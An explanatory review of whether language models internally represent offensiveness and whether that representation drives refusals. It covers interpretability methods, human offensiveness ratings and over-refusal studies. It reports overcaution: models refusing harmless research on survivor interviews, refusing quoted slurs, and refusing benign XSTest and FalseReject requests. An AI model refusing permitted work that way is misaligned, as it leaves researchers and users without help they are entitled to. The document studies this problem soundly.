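# Whether Language Models Represent Offensiveness Internally, and Whether That Representation Causes Refusal

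## The question and the tools used to study it

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train to carry out requests and to decline some, such as dangerous ones. These models also recognise rude and hateful wording, and they sometimes decline harmless requests that contain it. Does a chat model have an internal representation of offensiveness that resembles people's ratings? And does that representation cause the refusals, or does a different one, such as a representation of harmfulness?

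A language model that judged requests by wording alone would refuse some harmless requests and answer some dangerous ones. For example, a student might copy out a sentence containing a racial slur from an old newspaper and ask when the word came into use. The slur would offend many readers, but answering the question would hurt nobody. Another user might politely ask for the steps to build a bomb, using no offensive words, and an answer could get people killed.

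### Offensiveness, toxicity, harmfulness and refusal

Offensiveness is how strongly a word or text offends people, and researchers measure it by collecting ratings. A slur scores high, while a request for bomb-making instructions scores low. A separate scale, tabooness, measures how unacceptable raters think society finds a word.

Toxicity is the score that an automatic classifier gives to rude, hateful or abusive text. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free online service. Its *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and explains that the score estimates how likely someone is to perceive the text that way. The score therefore predicts people's reactions rather than measuring them. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026)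 calls the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how heavily research came to depend on this proprietary tool. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Classifiers of this kind have particular trouble with the student's request because the student mentions the slur without using it against anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that software that confuses the two can mistake counterspeech, text that quotes hateful claims in order to oppose them, for hate speech. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) checked for the same problem. Counterspeech in that study had scored high on toxicity, so the researchers deleted quoted passages, replaced common slurs with the word "person",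 and scored the replies again.

A request's harmfulness is the likelihood that fulfilling it would cause harm, regardless of how it is worded. This likelihood is close to zero for the student's request and high for the bomb request.

Refusal is a property of the model's reply, not of the user's request. A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked, and researchers call this over-refusal when the request is harmless. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because a reply can lack those phrases and still be gibberish, they add a separate safety score, using another model, Llama Guard 2, to label the reply's content safe or unsafe. This only partly solves the problem. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal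 in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a later Llama Guard often gave low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant text, so they switched to a classifier that checks whether the reply does what the harmful request asked for.

### The chain and its rivals

Suppose the model declines the student's request. One explanation is a chain with five links:

wording → representation of offence → judgement of harm → refusal signal → reply

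One hypothesis is that a slur activates a representation of offence, which raises the model's harm signal, an internal signal that is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The harm signal then raises a refusal signal, and the model begins its reply with "I'm sorry". The later steps already have some support. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that the harm and refusal signals are separate, so a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. Yeo and colleagues found that features for harm act on features for refusal. It is still unknown whether a representation of offence affects either signal.

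There are three hypotheses to distinguish. Offence may drive refusal, either directly or through the judgement of harm, as in the chain above. Harm may instead drive refusal while offence only correlates with it, since people who ask for harmful things often use ugly language. Or both may contribute to the refusal signal separately. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) open their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, with nearly the same problem. They ask whether a given refusal was produced by a concept of toxicity or by a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. They argue that a refusal based on the concept is much more likely to carry over safely to new cases. The same reasoning applies to offence and harm. If offence drives refusal, a model may answer a polite request for help building a bomb and refuse a historian who quotes offensive language.

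A model's behaviour alone cannot show which of the three hypotheses is correct, because all three allow the same refusals. Researchers therefore study what happens inside the model between the request and the reply.

### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list step by step. The numbers are the model's activations. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Each part adds its output to what is already there:

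new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel that all components read from and write to. Where researchers measure activations matters. Arditi and colleagues take them at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

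A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions. Much of the research assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the property the text has. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find decent support for a weak version, that some properties work this way, and plenty of counterexamples to the claim that all do. They recommend treating the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

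The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Collect activations for texts that have the property and for texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

r = μ(with) − μ(without)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit direction r̂. Three operations then cover most of the experiments in this field:

- projection, which measures how much of the property an activation x has: p = r̂ · x
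- steering, which adds some amount α of the direction: x′ = x + αr̂
- ablation, which removes whatever lies along the direction: x′ = x − (r̂ · x)r̂

A two-dimensional example using valence, how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, shows how these tools work. Suppose pleasant words have a mean activation of (3, 1) and unpleasant words a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is (1, 0). A word with activation (2.5, 2) has a projection of 2.5 onto this direction, closer to the pleasant mean's 3 than the unpleasant mean's 1. Steering with α = 2 moves the activation to (4.5, 2). Ablating the direction from the original activation gives (0, 2). Neither operation changes the second coordinate, so any property it carries is unaffected.

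In the toy case, ablation sets the word's projection to 0. Unpleasant words average 1, so this pushes the word past the unpleasant end of the scale rather than making it neutral. Mean ablation instead substitutes the overall average (here 2), which gives (2, 2). Zero can also be an unusual value in real activation spaces, in which case a change in behaviour after ablation may come from that value and not from missing information.

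There are other methods for finding a direction, and for a property as clear-cut as sentiment, the choice of method makes a modest difference. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, compared five methods on positive and negative adjectives in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early and very small model. The difference in means and the weights of a trained classifier pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means identical directions. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 72.6%, while the figure for a random direction was below 3%.

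The choice of texts matters more, because a difference in means captures everything that differs on average between the two groups. Arditi and colleagues contrast 128 harmful instructions from collections of attack prompts with 128 harmless ones from a general instruction set. Such groups can also differ in topic and tone, and if the harmful instructions are ruder, the resulting direction will partly reflect offence. Matched pairs reduce this problem. Yeo and colleagues give the example of asking for the steps to build a bomb and the steps to build a cake, which differ in one word. Finding a direction for offence rather than harm requires pairs that differ in offensiveness but not in harm, such as the student's question with the slur and the same question with a neutral word in its place.

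### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes w · x + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and turns the result into a label or, for something like an offensiveness rating, a predicted score. The weights w also form a direction, so a probe can be used as a steering vector. High accuracy on words left out of training means the property can be read from the activations. The main danger is that a very flexible probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the model. One safeguard, which Barez and colleagues recommend reporting, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with the real probe's. No safeguard removes the limitation, noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that researchers must decide beforehand which property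 to look for.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not need that decision. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, drawn from a learned set much larger than the number of dimensions. Its training penalises two things together, the error in rebuilding the activation and the total strength of the active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, z lists the feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. The feature set is large because models seem to encode more properties than they have dimensions, which leaves single neurons responding to several unrelated things. An SAE is trained without concept labels, but it can still learn a feature for slurs. A researcher, or more often another language model, labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These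 labels may be unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. They also note that often fewer than half the features recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational. To find out whether a feature labelled "hate speech" affects refusal, researchers have to change the feature and observe the reply.

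### Four standards of evidence

The weakest standard is **decodability**, which requires only that a property can be read from the activations. Evidence from probes, projections and SAE labels meets this standard, but it does not show that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. In one type of network trained on these pairs, a probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% for chance. The tense information had largely come from the word representations that the networks started with. When the researchers started with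 random representations instead, accuracy on ordinary data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, the networks also encoded properties that appeared in the data as pure noise.

The same lesson applies to offence. A language model's training text contains many slurs, which appear in different contexts from neutral words. Almost any model that predicts text well will probably encode this difference, whether or not its refusal training linked refusal to it. Finding an offence direction in a chat model is therefore unsurprising.

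A representation is sufficient for a behaviour if switching it on produces the behaviour. The usual test is steering, which here means adding the offence direction to the model's activations during a harmless request and checking whether the model refuses. Directions that detect a property well often fail this test. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, distinguishes gambling losses and gains that are still open from those already settled, a difference that changes how much risk people take. A direction derived from 756 matched pairs of prompts separated new prompts correctly. Steering along it over 648 prompts left the median bet unchanged at every strength, while steering in either direction raised the mean bet slightly, by 11.80 francs at −50 and 7.24 at +50. The model may still use the distinction when it bets, and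 the direction may be a poor way to control it, because a closely related direction barely changed the model's answers even when the question was directly about whether an outcome was settled.

Other recent work also suggests that a direction that predicts a property well can be a poor one for steering it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the parts of activation space that have the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy drops only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improves substantially, which means that an ordinary probe relies partly on directions that have little effect on later computation. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of models that face conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the classes raised the target score only from 0.132 to 0.156. An average of four probes, one for each type of conflict,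 raised it to 0.530. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's estimate of its audience's expertise was readable but did not respond to steering.

Positive steering results also need careful interpretation. Strong steering can make the text incoherent without reducing its score to zero. One setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides* scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops. Strong steering may also produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses without steering, so a positive result can show that a representation is able to cause the behaviour without showing that it normally does.

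A representation is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which Arditi and colleagues apply at every layer and every token so that the direction cannot reappear later in the computation. For refusal itself, they report a single direction that passes both this test and the steering test. If refusals continue after a researcher removes the offence direction, offence may play no part, or the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If refusals stop, the cause is still uncertain, because the ablation may have damaged the representation of a related property, most obviously harm.

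**Mediation.** The most demanding standard asks whether a cause has its effect by way of a particular representation. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the method to language models. Mueller and colleagues write the quantity of interest, the indirect effect, as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, z the suspected mediator, z₁ its natural value, z₂ a value the researcher imposes, and m some measure of the output, here the probability of refusal.

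In an invented example, a model refuses the student's question with probability 0.6 when it contains the slur and 0.1 when a neutral word replaces it, so the slur adds 0.5. If refusal falls to 0.2 when the question keeps the slur but the offence representation is held at its value for the neutral version, the indirect effect is 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 of the slur's effect does not pass through that representation. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses this method. The 2020 work ran the test in reverse, which here would mean keeping the neutral wording and setting the offence representation to its value for the slur. Refusal might then rise only to 0.3, an indirect effect of 0.2. The two results can differ because a model is not linear, and the offence representation may affect refusal more when something else about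 the slur is also present.

Mediation is what separates the hypotheses. For a request with a slur that the model refuses, they predict the following:

| What drives refusal | Remove offence, let harm respond | Remove offence, hold harm fixed | Remove harm, hold offence fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence, directly | Refusal falls | Refusal falls | No change |
| Offence, through the judgement of harm | Refusal falls | No change | Refusal falls |
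| Harm, with offence only correlated | No change | No change | Refusal falls |
| Both, by separate routes | Refusal falls | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |

An experiment that only ablates offence fills in only the first column of results, where three of the four rows look alike. The offence and harm directions may overlap, so steering offence can also change harm. If the cosine between them is 0.5, adding 2 units of offence also adds 1 unit of harm, which the researcher has to remove to hold harm fixed.

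## How people rate the offensiveness of words

Researchers usually measure the offensiveness of words with norm ratings. To collect them, psychologists show a list of words to a sample of people, ask them to judge one property, and average the answers for each word. *Machine individuality* (2026) lists several sets of these ratings. In one, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 4,668 words, with about 33 ratings per word. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses such ratings as stand-ins for parts of a word's meaning, and acknowledges that they are imperfect.

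Most studies use a numbered scale, for example from 1 (not offensive) to 7 (very offensive). The method is simple, but people use the numbers differently. Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Ruddit* that someone who has just read several vicious comments may rate a moderately offensive one as less offensive than they otherwise would. In best–worst scaling, raters instead see a few items and pick the most and the least offensive. If a rater shown A, B, C and D picks A as most offensive and D as least, those choices give the order of every pair except B and C. Each item appears in many different sets, and its score depends on how often people pick it as the most or the least offensive. But the scores are relative to the list, so the mildest word in a list of slurs gets a low score, however offensive it is.

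### Personal offence and social taboo

A word can be taboo without offending the person who hears it, so Kristin Janschewitz measured the two separately in her 2008 norms for English taboo words. Her 78 raters scored each word for offensiveness (their own reaction) and tabooness (how they thought society reacts). They gave higher scores for tabooness, so they apparently believed that other people minded these words more than they did themselves.

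Roest, Visser and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Dutch taboo norms*, found the same gap in Dutch. They had 87 psychology students rate 672 words, 202 of them taboo, on 7-point scales. The taboo words averaged 3.59 for how taboo they are in general and 2.83 for how taboo they are to the rater personally.

Religious students and the other students largely agreed on how socially taboo the words were, but the religious students took them more personally. The 18 religious students gave taboo words an average of 3.69 for general taboo, close to the other students' 3.57. For personal taboo, the averages were 3.41 and 2.68. The religious group is small, but Janschewitz also found that religious raters took more offence at taboo words.

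The Dutch students also rated how insulting each word is, which is closer to offensiveness than tabooness is. Words that scored high on taboo usually scored high on insult too, and the taboo ratings accounted for 68% of the variance in the insult ratings. The main exceptions were sexual terms such as "erection", "orgasm" and "sperm", which are taboo but rarely used as insults. Some of these words are mildly pleasant. Of the words that scored at least 2 for taboo, 19 had a valence above the midpoint of the scale, while none of the words that scored at least 2 for insult did.

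### Which properties predict tabooness

Janschewitz proposed that a word is taboo when it combines negative valence with high arousal. In *Building the perfect curse word* (2020), Jamie Reilly and colleagues tested a longer list of properties that might make a word taboo. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Perfecting the profane*, 190 online raters each scored about 500 words for tabooness on a scale from 1 to 9. The analysis covered 1,194 words, with an average of roughly 80 ratings per word. The database Reilly offers in *Psycho/Neurolinguistic Databases & Resources* has 1,205 words.

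The researchers started with 23 possible predictors, and their final model accounted for 43% of the variance in tabooness. Valence and arousal contributed most. Words about body parts, bodily acts, gender or disease tended to be more taboo. Taboo words also had more obstruents, which are consonants such as *t* and *k* that obstruct the flow of air. Word length seemed to make no difference, according to Temple University.

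More than half of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it must be noise in the ratings, and some probably reflects facts specific to individual words. Reilly and colleagues suggest that "welfare" and "abortion" could become taboo in time, because they already share many of the properties of taboo words. A representation built only from those properties would overestimate how offensive such words are today.

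### Thirteen languages in seventeen countries

Researchers chose the taboo words for both the Dutch norms and Janschewitz's, but speakers supplied them for *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024). In 18 laboratories across 17 countries, 1,046 native speakers of 13 languages wrote down every taboo word they could think of. Each laboratory kept up to 252 words that at least 3% of its participants had listed, and added half as many ordinary words for comparison.

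A second sample then rated the words on six properties: offensiveness, tabooness, valence, arousal, concreteness and the age at which people learn the word. For each property, 455 people rated the words six at a time by best–worst scaling. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

Among the taboo words, offensiveness and tabooness had an average correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for only about half of the variance in the other. The English words with the largest gap between the two were "sex" and "vagina", which fits the Dutch result. In the Dutch data, personal and general taboo are much more closely related, and one accounts for 96% of the variance in the other. This is partly because the Dutch figure covers all 672 words, including hundreds of neutral and pleasant ones that raise the correlation by scoring near the bottom on both scales.

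Sulpizio and colleagues next predicted both ratings from the other properties and from how often each word appears in written text. The coefficients give the change in the predicted rating when one property rises by one unit and the rest stay fixed:

| Property | Tabooness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.515 | −0.724 |
| Arousal | 0.496 | 0.354 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 0.181 | −0.019 |
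| Concreteness | 0.068 | −0.071 |
| Written frequency (logarithm) | −0.009 | −0.012 |

If two words differ only in valence, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.2, the model predicts that the less pleasant word will be 0.21 higher in tabooness and 0.29 higher in offensiveness. If they differ by the same amount only in arousal, it predicts that the more arousing word will be 0.20 higher in tabooness and 0.14 higher in offensiveness. Personal offence therefore depends more on how unpleasant a word is than on how intense it is, while social taboo depends about equally on both. This would explain the sexual terms, which can be arousing without being unpleasant. The frequency coefficients look tiny partly because log frequency covers a much wider range than 0 to 1.

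The same five properties separated taboo words from ordinary ones with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for always guessing the larger group. When the researchers left one sample out and tested their statistical model on it, accuracy ranged from 75.0% for Setswana to 92.7% for British English. A probe on a language model could therefore tell taboo words from ordinary ones quite well using only how unpleasant, intense and rare they are, even if the language model didn't represent offensiveness itself.

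Frequency is a particular worry because language models learn from text, and more offensive words appear less often in writing. A representation of rarity could therefore be mistaken for a weak representation of offensiveness. Despite this rarity, the participants listed more offensive words more readily. Written frequency is a good guide to how familiar ordinary words are, but its correlation with how many people listed a taboo word was only 0.03.

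### Differences between countries

Sex-related words and slurs were among the words rated worst in most samples. Sexual words dominated the top of the lists in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples, while slurs were especially prominent in the English-speaking and Central European ones. Blasphemies were among the 20 most taboo or most offensive words only in Italy.

Those comparisons mix differences in language with differences in culture. For a cleaner comparison within one language, Sulpizio and colleagues collected English ratings in Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States. Between any two countries, ratings of the words they shared correlated above 0.70 for offensiveness and above 0.65 for tabooness. This agreement is substantial, but ratings of some words differed between countries. Raters in all five countries found the N-word extremely offensive, though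 British raters considered it less taboo than the others did. "Dick" was about equally taboo everywhere, but its offensiveness varied a great deal. "Retard" was more offensive but less taboo in the United States than in Canada or Australia. In Spanish, the homophobic slur *maricón* was equally taboo in Spain and Chile but more offensive in Spain.

A model trained on text from all over the English-speaking world has no single correct set of ratings to match. A researcher who compares the model with ratings from Americans is testing whether it represents what offends Americans.

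### From words to whole comments

People usually encounter offensive words in sentences, and Hada and colleagues collected ratings of whole comments. They showed 725 raters in the United States 6,000 Reddit comments in sets of four, and the raters picked the most and least offensive comment in each set. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. A comment's score is the share of its judgements that picked it as most offensive minus the share that picked it as least offensive. A comment picked as most offensive 24 times and least offensive 6 times would score 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and its lower end represents supportive comments, so it measures something slightly broader than the word norms do.

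Valence and arousal predict much less here. Hada and colleagues used an existing word list to average the valence of the words in each comment, and found a correlation with offensiveness of only −0.30, which explains about 9% of the variance. For arousal, the correlation was 0.26, which explains about 7%. Averages over single words therefore capture little of a comment's offensiveness. Because such averages miss sarcasm, negation and the target of a remark, the weak correlations do not show that offensive comments are only slightly unpleasant to read.

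Swear words are a better but still imperfect clue. The 868 comments with at least one swear word tended to score towards the offensive end, but some scored low because the writer swore out of enthusiasm, as in "Hell yes". Other comments were offensive without swearing, such as one that mockingly compared someone's looks to those of "a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection".

To test how much automatic prediction depends on swearing, the researchers dropped those 868 comments and retrained their models on the remaining 5,132. The best model was HateBERT, a language model with extra training on comments from banned Reddit communities. The correlation between its predictions and the human scores fell from 0.886 to 0.808. For the weakest model, an older type of network, the correlation fell from 0.831 to 0.704.

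Removing the comments with swear words also removes many of the most offensive ones, and correlations tend to shrink when scores cover a narrower range, so the drop may not be due to the swear words themselves. In another of the paper's tests, which kept only comments that scored between −0.5 and 0.5, swearing included, HateBERT's correlation fell even further, to 0.781. Its average squared error was also slightly lower without the swearing comments (0.023 against 0.025). It is safer to conclude only that a model can predict offensiveness well from text with no listed swear words in it.

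### Limits of the ratings

The raters do not represent the general public. The Dutch sample consisted of psychology students, two thirds of them women. Sulpizio and colleagues recruited raters aged 18 to 40 and warned participants about the content in advance. They note that people who volunteer for such a study may be harder to offend than the general population.

The other words in a list can also affect how people rate a word. Roest and colleagues got lower arousal ratings than an earlier Dutch study for most of the words the two studies shared, and Janschewitz found the same pattern in English. Roest's and Janschewitz's lists both included many taboo words, and raters may have got used to them.

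A more basic problem is that a word on a list has no speaker, listener or purpose, so raters have to imagine a context, and they may imagine different ones. In *The pragmatics of swearing* (2008), Jay and Janschewitz set out to explain how swearing varies with context. Research reported by the University of Illinois suggests that the effects of taboo words on readers and listeners depend largely on context and on how easily they take offence.

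This matters most for slurs. Some groups have reclaimed slurs that outsiders use against them, so a word that is friendly between two members of the group may be an attack when an outsider says it. A norm rating gives both uses the same number. It also gives the same number to a slur shouted at a stranger and the one in the student's question. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that targeted groups' opinions are important, but they did not recruit raters from those groups, partly because the work could be traumatic for them.

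Averages also hide disagreement. Researchers usually check norms by splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' average scores. The correlation was 0.99 for both general taboo and insult in the Dutch norms, and 0.88 for the Reddit scores. A high correlation means that a similar sample would produce similar averages, even if individuals disagree. If half of all raters gave a word 1 and the other half gave it 7, large random halves would each average about 4, and the word would look reliably moderate.

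Correlations can miss differences between groups for a similar reason. Dutch men's and women's insult ratings correlated at 0.98, but women rated taboo words as more insulting on average (3.26 versus 2.85). Sulpizio and colleagues found no structural difference between men's and women's ratings in their data, but best–worst scores cannot show whether one group takes more offence overall.

### What would count as a match

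Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations and wants to call it offensiveness. A high correlation with the ratings is not enough, since valence, arousal and frequency would produce one too. The direction has to improve on them. If p is a word's projection onto the direction, the researcher can fit

offensiveness = b₀ + b₁ · valence + b₂ · arousal + b₃ · log frequency + b₄ · p

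and check whether including p gives better predictions for words that played no part in finding the direction. There is reason to think that something remains to predict. Madan, Schafer and colleagues studied how people decide whether a string of letters is a real word, and found that word frequency and tabooness explained performance better than arousal, valence or offensiveness did. Taboo words evidently have some effect on people beyond being unpleasant and intense, although in that task the effect went with the social rule rather than with personal offence.

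This test may be too strict. Sulpizio and colleagues could not tell whether words become taboo because they are unpleasant or become unpleasant because people punish their use, and they cite some evidence for the second. If a slur is unpleasant because it is offensive, controlling for valence removes part of what the researcher is looking for. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a direction represents offensiveness, but a direction could fail and still carry some information about it.

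The test should also include a comparison among taboo words only, because a direction could score well on a mixed list just by separating taboo words from neutral ones. Among taboo words, the direction should rank slurs above sexual terms that are equally taboo but offend people less. Its score can be judged against how well human groups agree with each other. Ratings from some pairs of English-speaking countries correlate only slightly above 0.70, so a model that reached 0.70 on the same words would agree with one country's raters nearly as well as the other country's raters do.

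The last requirement is sensitivity to context, which no list of single words can test. The projection should stay low for "Hell yes" and rise for a cruel remark that contains no swear words or slurs. It should be higher when a writer aims a slur at someone than when a historian quotes it, though it need not drop to zero for the quotation, because many readers find some slurs offensive even when quoted. To know how far it should drop, researchers would need people to rate the same slur in matched sentences that differ only in how the writer uses it.

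## When models refuse offensive wording in practice

A model may refuse a harmless research task when the text contains slurs or describes violence. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* when they asked two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The models received the interviews mostly in short passages. Across 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing the text, the models refused an average of 44% of requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

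The model most often objected that the survivors' accounts of violence were too graphic. In some replies it declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", and in others it declined to sexualise or objectify survivors. It also refused many passages about sex or race, although both topics were central to the original interviews. It almost always refused passages containing the N-word, even though the speakers did not use it as an insult. These refusals occurred even though most prompts gave the model the role of an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences.

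This is the nearest real case to the student's question about the old newspaper, but it does not prove that the slur caused the refusals. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the same passages with and without the word, and passages that contained it may also have contained more violence or sex. The stated reasons are weak evidence too. A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what produced the refusal. The researchers also sorted the explanations by keyword and put "dangerous", "harmful", "graphic" and "disturbing" in one category, so they counted objections to harm and objections to offence together.

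Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two models, rarely refused in another study. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models to improve Twitter posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism. Some of the posts contained hate speech. Llama 3.1 8B refused 0.56% of the requests, seven other models refused between 0.32% and 1.85%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89%. These rates cover all the posts, so they probably understate how often the models refused the offensive ones, though they also count empty and garbled replies as refusals. Even so, the contrast with the interviews suggests that refusal depends heavily on the task and the surrounding text, not only on whether offensive words appear.

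### Harmful text inside harmless tasks

The interviews were distressing but not dangerous. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, studied text that is itself harmful. They generated 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, harassment and graphic violence, and combined each with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining the text.

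OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for text that breaks the company's rules, labeled each reply as harmful or harmless. Refusals were not counted separately, so a harmless label could mean that the model refused, that it toned the text down, or that the classifier missed the harm. The classifier agreed with human labels about 80% of the time.

On average, the nine models gave a harmful reply for 51.2% of the texts when translating them, 40.0% when summarising them, and 7.1% when they only had to write new posts on the same topic. GPT-5.2 was less strict than the older GPT-4 Turbo, giving a harmful reply in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 1.9.

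Graphically violent texts led to harmful replies most often, in 4.8 of the nine tasks on average, and hateful texts least often, in 0.9. The high figure is surprising because graphic violence was the most common reason given for refusing in the interviews. The low figure for hate is consistent with offensive wording causing refusal, but a judgement of harm would explain it equally well, because the hateful texts were harmful as well as offensive.

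In a further test with 94 hateful texts, Chu and colleagues told the models to check whether each text was safe before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the rates for the other five models all fell below 5%. The models could evidently recognise the texts as harmful, but they often translated them anyway without that instruction. A model's ability to recognise harmful or offensive text is therefore poor evidence that the model will refuse to work with such text.

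Chu and colleagues argue that a model should refuse, as professional translators must when a text could harm the public, but Zhu and colleagues object to refusals because they erased parts of the survivors' accounts.

### Softening the text without refusing

Models can also respond to offensive wording by changing it. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times. The instruction did not mention tone. The model refused in 232 of its 70,041 replies (0.33%).

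Ten linguists then labelled a sample of the originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which were which. These labels are closer to offensiveness than to harmfulness. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo when paraphrased, while 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite. One greeting with a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual". Of the polite sentences, 87.1% stayed polite.

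GPT-4o-mini rarely refuses in response to offensive language, so counting only refusals would understate how much it reacts. If the model represents offensiveness internally, that representation may affect its choice of words without affecting whether it refuses.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training, but they did not test a model without such training or compare the results with human paraphrases. A paraphrase has to replace words, and most substitutes for a slur are milder, so some softening would probably occur without safety training.

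### Tests of over-refusal

To measure over-refusal directly, researchers write harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, along with 200 dangerous requests. One harmless request is about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and its dangerous counterpart is about killing a person. Other harmless requests use figures of speech, ask for definitions, or concern video games and historical events. The dangerous requests are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

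Llama 2, with the system prompt (standing instructions) that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. But wording was not the only influence, since removing the system prompt cut full refusals of the same requests to 14%. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were responses to questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as "What is James Bond's social security number?", which contains no alarming words.

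More recent models usually do better. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on XSB, a similar set of 340 harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran several tests on six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports XSTest results for a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B with extra training in how to refuse.

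| Test and year of results | Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 2023 | Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% |
| XSTest, 2023 | GPT-4 | 8.4% |
| XSB, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% |
| XSB, 2025 | Llama 3.3 | 5.4% |
| XSB, 2025 | DeepSeek-Coder | 21.1% |
| XSB, 2025 | Qwen2-VL | 27.4% |
| XSTest, 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B, extra training | 3.6–9.2% |
| XSTest, 2026 | Six production models | 0.4–2.8% |
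| FalseReject, 2026 | The same six models | 15.2–45.2% |

The improvement on XSTest is probably smaller than it looks. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two judge models both labelled it one, whereas the other studies' figures include partial refusals. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it. The six production models refused far more of the requests in FalseReject, a larger and newer collection, so over-refusal has not disappeared.

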